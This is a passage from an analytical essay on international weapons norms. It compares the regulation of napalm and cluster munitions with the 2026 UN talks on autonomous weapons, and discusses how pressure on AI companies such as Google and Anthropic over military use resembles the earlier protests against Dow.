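Comparing napalm with cluster munitions can rule out causes that the two weapons shared, but not every difference between them. Opposition to the Vietnam War, for example, might have produced both the attention to napalm and the pressure for a treaty, but US forces used both weapons in that war, so opposition to it cannot explain the different outcomes unless it focused more on napalm. Rosert says that it did, because people associated napalm with fire and already knew of it from the Korean War. Her evidence for the second reason is thin, since newspapers in the 1960s hardly ever mentioned Korea when they wrote about napalm. She suggests that readers had tacit knowledge of its use there, which is possible but difficult to check.

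Rosert's search terms may exaggerate the gap. She searched the press for "napalm", "cluster bomb", "cluster munition", "cluster weapon" and "fragmentation bomb", but not for period terms such as "pellet bomb", so she will have missed some coverage of cluster munitions. The missing articles would have had to contain about 2,800 more passages on cluster munitions, over six times as many as she found, to close the gap. She also left "incendiary" out of the press search, which may have lowered the count for napalm. She still found a large gap when she searched the meeting records more broadly, for any mention of "cluster" or "fragmentation".

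Both newspapers are in English, and coverage in Stockholm or Mexico City might have mattered more to the governments that proposed the bans. Rosert replies that decision-makers around the world read the New York Times, that it printed letters and press extracts from other regions, and that the Guardian offsets its American bias. Napalm's lead was greatest in the UN debates, which included speakers from all over the world.

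The events of 1978 do not easily fit a simple version of the theory. As the CCW talks opened, the press paid more attention to cluster munitions than to napalm because of a scandal over Israel's use of American cluster bombs against civilian targets in Lebanon, yet the negotiations carried on as before. Rosert points out that this was a single event with no follow-up, so it could not establish the issue. That is consistent with her model, but it means that a reputation built up over years matters more than brief press attention.

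Protocol I is a more basic test of whether a rule needs salience. In it, states banned weapons that injure with undetectable fragments, although the public took little interest in them. Hardly any army relied on such weapons, so the ban required almost no sacrifice. The ban shows that a rule does not always need salience. Rosert doesn't claim otherwise, and she expects salience to matter most where governments resist a norm.

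Protocol II is a harder case, because armies valued landmines. States agreed to restrict mines in 1980, although no international campaign against them existed until six organisations began to plan one in 1992. The restrictions were modest, and Borrie describes their practical effect as tiny. Protocol III was also weak, despite the attention napalm had received. The 1980 texts therefore do not show that public attention leads to stricter rules, although a defender of the salience model could attribute Protocol II's weakness to how little attention mines received.

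Rosert acknowledges that salience is not sufficient to produce a norm and does not matter in every case. She expects her findings to apply mainly when pressure comes from outside government, states are likely to resist, and the issue is ethical enough to arouse the public and not too technical. She also sets aside the effects of mobilisation, pressure and framing on salience, and accepts that in other cases they may come first or influence it in turn. Within these limits, her evidence makes it likely that attention helped get napalm into the treaty, but it does not measure how much attention contributed compared with military interests.

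### Did the napalm norm protect cluster munitions?

In Rosert's second account, the napalm norm itself contributed to the delay. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary of her doctoral project from HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, argues that the norms against incendiaries and anti-personnel landmines had a permissive effect on cluster munitions, much as Protocol III may have had on white phosphorus. She adapted the idea from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald and tested it on several thousand documents from 1945 to 2008.

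The two accounts can both be true, but they have different implications. If cluster munitions merely lacked attention, the campaign against napalm did not affect their regulation. A permissive effect would mean that success against napalm made cluster munitions harder to restrict, perhaps because governments could say they had dealt with the cruellest arms, or because napalm made an ordinary explosive look mild.

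This argument is weaker for 1980 itself, because Sweden's group had largely abandoned the cluster proposal by 1976, four years before states agreed on any legal rule on napalm. Any permissive effect that early could only have come from the stigma on napalm or the negotiations about it. The argument is more promising for the years after 1980, when a treaty on inhumane weapons existed and left cluster munitions out. There is slight evidence that the landmine norm had a similar effect. Borrie cites a 1998 discussion by Gard of anti-personnel mines, which mentioned cluster rockets as an alternative for denying ground to an enemy.

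But the landmine campaign also helped bring about the later ban on cluster munitions. Mine clearance produced much of the evidence about unexploded submunitions, and organisations that had campaigned against mines later campaigned against cluster munitions. Evidently, a norm against one weapon can make a related weapon look acceptable for a time, but people who campaign for that norm can also gain experience they later use to oppose the related weapon.

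Rosert's list of *Publications* also includes *Norm Emergence as Agenda Diffusion*, a 2019 article on the failure and eventual success of cluster munition rules. Agenda diffusion is the spread of an issue from one body's agenda to another's. In these terms, napalm spread from the newspapers to the secretaries-general and the General Assembly, and from there into delegates' speeches in Geneva. Cluster munitions reached the agenda through Swedish experts and the ICRC, and when their sponsors lost interest, no other body was pressing to put them back on it.

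### The 2008 ban and its strains

Cluster munitions spread after 1980. In 1978, researchers knew of five models in production or development outside the United States; by 1994 a military reference work listed 64 types in 14 countries, only nine of them American. In the 1991 Gulf War the US-led coalition scattered between 24 and 30 million submunitions over Iraq and Kuwait. If 5% failed to explode, at least 1.2 million remained live on the ground. According to Borrie, such use usually attracted little international comment until the war in Kosovo at the end of the decade.

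Campaigners formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. The harm cluster munitions did to civilians in southern Lebanon in 2006 made the issue urgent, but CCW members still could not agree to negotiate restrictions. In February 2007 Norway began talks outside the CCW among willing governments, international organisations and campaigners. Their declared aim was to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". On 30 May 2008, 107 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons, and so goes much further than Protocol III does for napalm.

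The United States, Russia and China did not join the new ban on cluster munitions. CCW members kept negotiating a weaker agreement that might have included them, but in late 2011 more than 50 states rejected the draft because they thought it would undermine the ban. The consensus rule usually protects reluctant military powers, but in this case it allowed supporters of the ban to block the weaker agreement.

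Borrie gives most credit for the ban to campaigners and others who collected evidence and changed how governments understood the weapon, particularly its reliability and its effects on civilians. In Borrie's account, advocacy produced much of the attention, a possibility Rosert had set aside. The change of forum also mattered. Rosert could rule out the forum as a reason for the different outcomes in 1980, because both weapons were negotiated in the same one, but a total ban on cluster munitions became possible only when its supporters no longer needed the consent of the main users.

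In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Neither country belongs to the convention, so the transfer did not breach it. An American law bars the sale of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, though the president can waive it. The US government put the rate for these shells at 2.35%, while other estimates reached 14%. Völkerrechtsblog interviewed Rosert and the security researcher Frank Sauer in *Beyond Black and White* (2023). Rosert took President Biden's remark that the decision was "difficult" as a sign of the norm's strength. Sauer stressed that Ukraine was short of artillery and fighting for survival, and that it would have to live with the unexploded submunitions on its own land.

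Rosert guessed that the debate might even strengthen the norm, because Washington and Kyiv presented the transfer as an exception and no relevant actor was questioning the ban itself. She called this an educated guess, perhaps coloured by wishful thinking, and it has since become harder to support. In March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first country to withdraw from the convention, saying it might need the weapons to defend itself. A withdrawal threatens the norm more than a dispute over one delivery does, because the country leaving rejects the obligation itself.

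The convention still has broad support. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries, although it describes the treaty as under pressure. Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026) reports that members held their third review conference in September 2026 in Laos, one of the worst-affected countries. Members also have a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) welcomes for its attention to environmental harm.

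Most of the current harm from cluster munitions is caused by armies that the convention does not bind. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest annual total since the Cluster Munition Coalition began counting in 2010, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). Civilians made up 87% of the casualties, and most of the victims were in Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapons that year, and none of them had signed the convention.

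## Autonomous weapons: what carries over from napalm

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 in the CCW, the forum that produced Protocol III. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that April, and expert meetings began in 2014. In 2016 the members created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which has met yearly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

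The United States and Russia resisted from early on, objecting in 2019 to references to human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. A Review Conference in December 2021 agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed this on Russian and American opposition and noted that campaigners were considering a separate process, like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

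The experts still produced a text, and the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit. Most of this restates existing humanitarian law. The newer part is that states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting a system's targets, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make.

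All 128 members accepted a revised text in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). To reach consensus, the chair dropped a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut, and Switzerland called what remained a minimum basis for moving forward. Members still disagreed about what the text was for, and Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it would not become the basis for a binding instrument.

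### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2027. Mexico had also belonged to Sweden's group on napalm. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the proposal allowed 25 days of talks. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028.

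Support was broad, but more states backed negotiations than binding rules. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that on 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. An instrument need not be binding. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the Review Conference itself, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

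The United States and Russia wanted open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. By Thursday 19 November, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. According to Løvold, the majority then retreated from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

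News agencies confirm the main points. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that members had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, in The New Indian Express, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports that the target is 2028 and that states did not commit to binding rules. Reuters also reported that the agreement left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

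Earlier mandates in these talks had already used the word "elaborate". Those of 2021 and 2022, reproduced in GGE on LAWS (2022) and GGE on LAWS (2023), told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". From 2024 the experts were to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now, for the first time, they must produce the instrument itself. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) records that the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, but any member can still block any text in 2028, binding or not.

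The United States gave way in the last days of the 1980 conference, whereas in 2026 the majority gave way. The majority could have refused, as more than 50 states did over the weak cluster munitions draft in 2011, but those states were protecting a ban they already had, and the majority in 2026 had nothing comparable.

### Polls, protest and the governments that held out

Much of the hope campaigners might take from napalm rests on the idea that public attention can move reluctant governments. Rosert's study supports a limited version of this idea for 1980, but applying it to autonomous weapons is an inference from her work, not one of her findings.

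Public opinion today seems to favour regulation. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. Løvold reports similar results in France and Germany, and an earlier Ipsos poll found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries.

These figures probably overstate how firm the opposition is. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran two survey experiments in the United States for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Respondents became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. A government would make these arguments in wartime, and Dow's president had made a similar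 one for napalm.

A poll also measures people's answers rather than how much they think about the subject, which is closer to what Rosert means by salience. Press coverage is a better indicator. The two newspapers Rosert studied carried only two articles about the 1980 conference, whereas the three main news agencies all covered the one in 2026, so coverage of diplomacy doesn't explain why autonomous weapons have done worse than napalm. But napalm had been in the news through two wars, and people had marched, petitioned and gone to prison over it. The campaign against autonomous weapons has organised demonstrations, but nothing on the scale of the protests against Dow.

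The November outcome therefore counts against the simple claim that broad sympathy moves great powers. It doesn't refute Rosert, who never claimed that attention was sufficient. But her model would be little use if its defenders could blame every failure on too little attention. A fair test would need to count coverage and protest about autonomous weapons, as she did for napalm.

Military interest is a simpler explanation. American use of napalm was falling by 1980, while armies are only beginning to exploit autonomy. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States pledged in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons. The Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a strategy to speed up its adoption of AI. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides use AI-assisted drones. Neither government has the reason to compromise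 that the United States had in 1980.

### Stigma without a distinctive wound

The burns on napalm's victims were visible evidence against the weapon. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot easily show that autonomy caused the harm, because an autonomous drone kills with the same explosive as a piloted one, and a photograph of the casualty cannot show whether a person or a computer chose the target. To establish that, an investigator may need the weapon's software or the records of the unit that launched it, which armies rarely release.

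Most people's picture of autonomous weapons comes from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The name "killer robots" draws on that fear and has helped to make a technical subject known. It also suggests walking machines with a will of their own, which lets officials dismiss the concern as fantasy and draws attention away from the small drones that armies use. By contrast, British newspaper readers before March 1952 knew the word "napalm" but had no picture to go with it.

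Autonomous weapons already attract some moral condemnation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines that take lives without human control "morally repugnant", as the radio station WZDM reported, and Pope Leo XIV has urged quick action. But a stigma should also have consequences for users, and a government that announces that it intends to dominate autonomous weapons evidently expects little disgrace. The stigma may instead attach to giving up human control, since a Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such a stigma would be a weaker restraint than revulsion at a weapon, because a government can praise human judgement and still decide for itself how much is appropriate.

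A weapon can become stigmatized without causing a distinctive injury. Landmines wound much as other explosives do, but they were stigmatized because they kept killing civilians after wars ended. Autonomous weapons could be stigmatized too after a notorious massacre or a series of errors. Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to their use in Ukraine, though these had not changed the American or Russian position by November.

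### Indiscriminate or undignified?

Autonomous weapons meet only some of the conditions under which Rosert expects salience to matter most. States clearly resist the norm, but the pressure for it comes only partly from outside government, since some 100 governments also want binding rules. Another condition is that the issue be ethical and not too technical, and it is doubtful that autonomous weapons meet it. The moral question of whether a machine may decide to kill someone is easy to state, but the negotiations have centred on phrases such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would mobilise few people.

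In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against anti-personnel landmines and blinding lasers, but not with the one against napalm. They judged its strategy suboptimal because it followed a model built for different weapons. Unlike a landmine, which is a recognisable object that a treaty can prohibit, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, often through software. Rosert and Sauer therefore favour a duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

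They also object to the campaign's emphasis on indiscriminateness, the charge that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. If recognition technology improves, that charge will weaken and could eventually turn into an argument for the weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers.

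Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. A machine does not understand what it means to end a life. When it selects a person by matching sensor data to a profile, nobody has considered that person as a human being, so the machine treats its victim as an object. They argue that this is wrong even if the machine never makes a mistake and the victim is a soldier who is a lawful target. Better engineering can't remove the objection, and the public can understand it without technical knowledge.

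In reply, Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) accepts that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but points out that other weapons do too. An artillery crew shelling coordinates, for example, does not consider its victims as individuals either. Since "dignity" also has several meanings, Sharkey advises campaigners to combine it with other objections rather than rely on it alone. If an autonomous weapon really did kill fewer civilians, anyone who rejected it for the sake of dignity would also have to explain why the extra deaths were acceptable.

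The history of napalm suggests a further problem, which Rosert and Sauer do not discuss. The dignity argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians, as did the argument that napalm was too cruel to use on anyone. Negotiators left the cruelty argument out of Protocol III in 1980. The December 2025 draft does not use the word "dignity", although it mentions "ethical considerations" and the principles of humanity. So the argument most likely to arouse the public may be the one that military powers are least willing to write into law. The dignity argument could still draw people to the cause, while most of the legal text rests on protecting civilians.

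### A definition by capability

The experts on autonomous weapons have so far avoided the gap that the words "primarily designed" left in Protocol III. In September 2026 their chair said that the working definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A manufacturer could not escape the definition by selling an autonomous attack drone as a surveillance aircraft.

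The December 2025 draft also covers only systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The chair distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A missile sent against one identified tank column would apparently fall outside the definition, while a drone sent to destroy any tank it found in a district would fall inside it. The definition's reach will depend largely on how precisely attackers must identify a group before they launch.

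The largest gap concerns AI that recommends targets to a person. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently. Such software does not fire weapons, and a person approves each attack, so it would not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the approval had become a formality. A drone that could attack by itself would count even while its operator was approving every strike. This gap depends on the role of the human, while Protocol III's exception for smoke shells depends on design purpose, but the effect could be similar, because a practice that worries the same critics falls outside the rule.

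A treaty condemning machines that attack alone could conceivably have a permissive effect, because a government could then defend AI-assisted targeting by pointing to the officer who pressed the button. No such treaty exists, so nobody can yet observe this effect. Diplomats discuss the wider problem of military AI in other forums. At UN talks in 2026, many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, and Just Security reports that Kenya will host the fourth in April 2027.

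The definition could also narrow before 2028. The December draft allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and governments will presumably seek exclusions for weapons they already own.

### Norms made by practice

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces, like campaigners and diplomats, create norms, and that they do so by developing, testing and operating weapons. They call these standards procedural norms, meaning shared ideas about the proper way to do a task, and argue that these norms often conflict with fundamental norms and with what the public considers legitimate. They criticise scholars for looking mainly at norms that emerge from public deliberation.

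Ships and bases have for decades used air defence systems that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles with little human involvement. Bode and Tom Watts studied them in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and concluded that operators often lack the time or the understanding to question the systems' recommendations. Because militaries treat such supervision as normal, it may come to define what "human control" means before any treaty does.

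If Bode and Huelss are right, two more years of talks will affect the norm, because each month of use gives armies new routines and more reason to defend them. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes the war in Ukraine as a "grim laboratory" for increasingly autonomous systems. The Associated Press, citing activists, reported in November that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in some instances and were not widely deployed, so practice has not yet settled the norm.

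The history of napalm, which Bode and Huelss did not study, qualifies this view. Napalm was used routinely in 1945 and in Korea, but it later became stigmatized. A weapon that seems normal because it is widely used can still become unacceptable. But napalm's reputation changed when the public learned what it did to people, and it is harder for the public to make a similar discovery when the objectionable feature is a decision inside a computer.

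### From Dow to the AI companies

The protests against Dow resemble the pressure on AI developers more than they resemble anything at Geneva. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles ruling out AI for weapons.

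Google's employees had an advantage over the students who picketed Dow because their company needed their skills and could not quickly replace them. Dow went on to interview more graduates than before. The protest's effect is also clearer at Google, which announced its withdrawal within months of the employees' letter, whereas Dow may have stopped making napalm only because it lost a bid. Other contractors, including Palantir, carried on Google's work, as others had with napalm. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

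In February 2026, the pressure came this time from the customer. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force.

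Dow's chairman had called his company a supplier and not a policy maker. In 2026 the government demanded that Anthropic accept the same role, and Anthropic declined. It could decline partly because a general-purpose model has many other buyers and its developer can set conditions on its use, while napalm had one main customer and one purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might later prove important for national defence. Anthropic's stated reason was fragile in the way Rosert and Sauer describe, because a more reliable model would remove the objection.

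A refusal by the leading developers would also have the least effect on the weapons that the Geneva talks are about. Armies want large models for analysing intelligence and proposing targets, and few companies make the best ones. But a drone that recognises a vehicle and dives at it can run on much smaller software, which is available from many suppliers.
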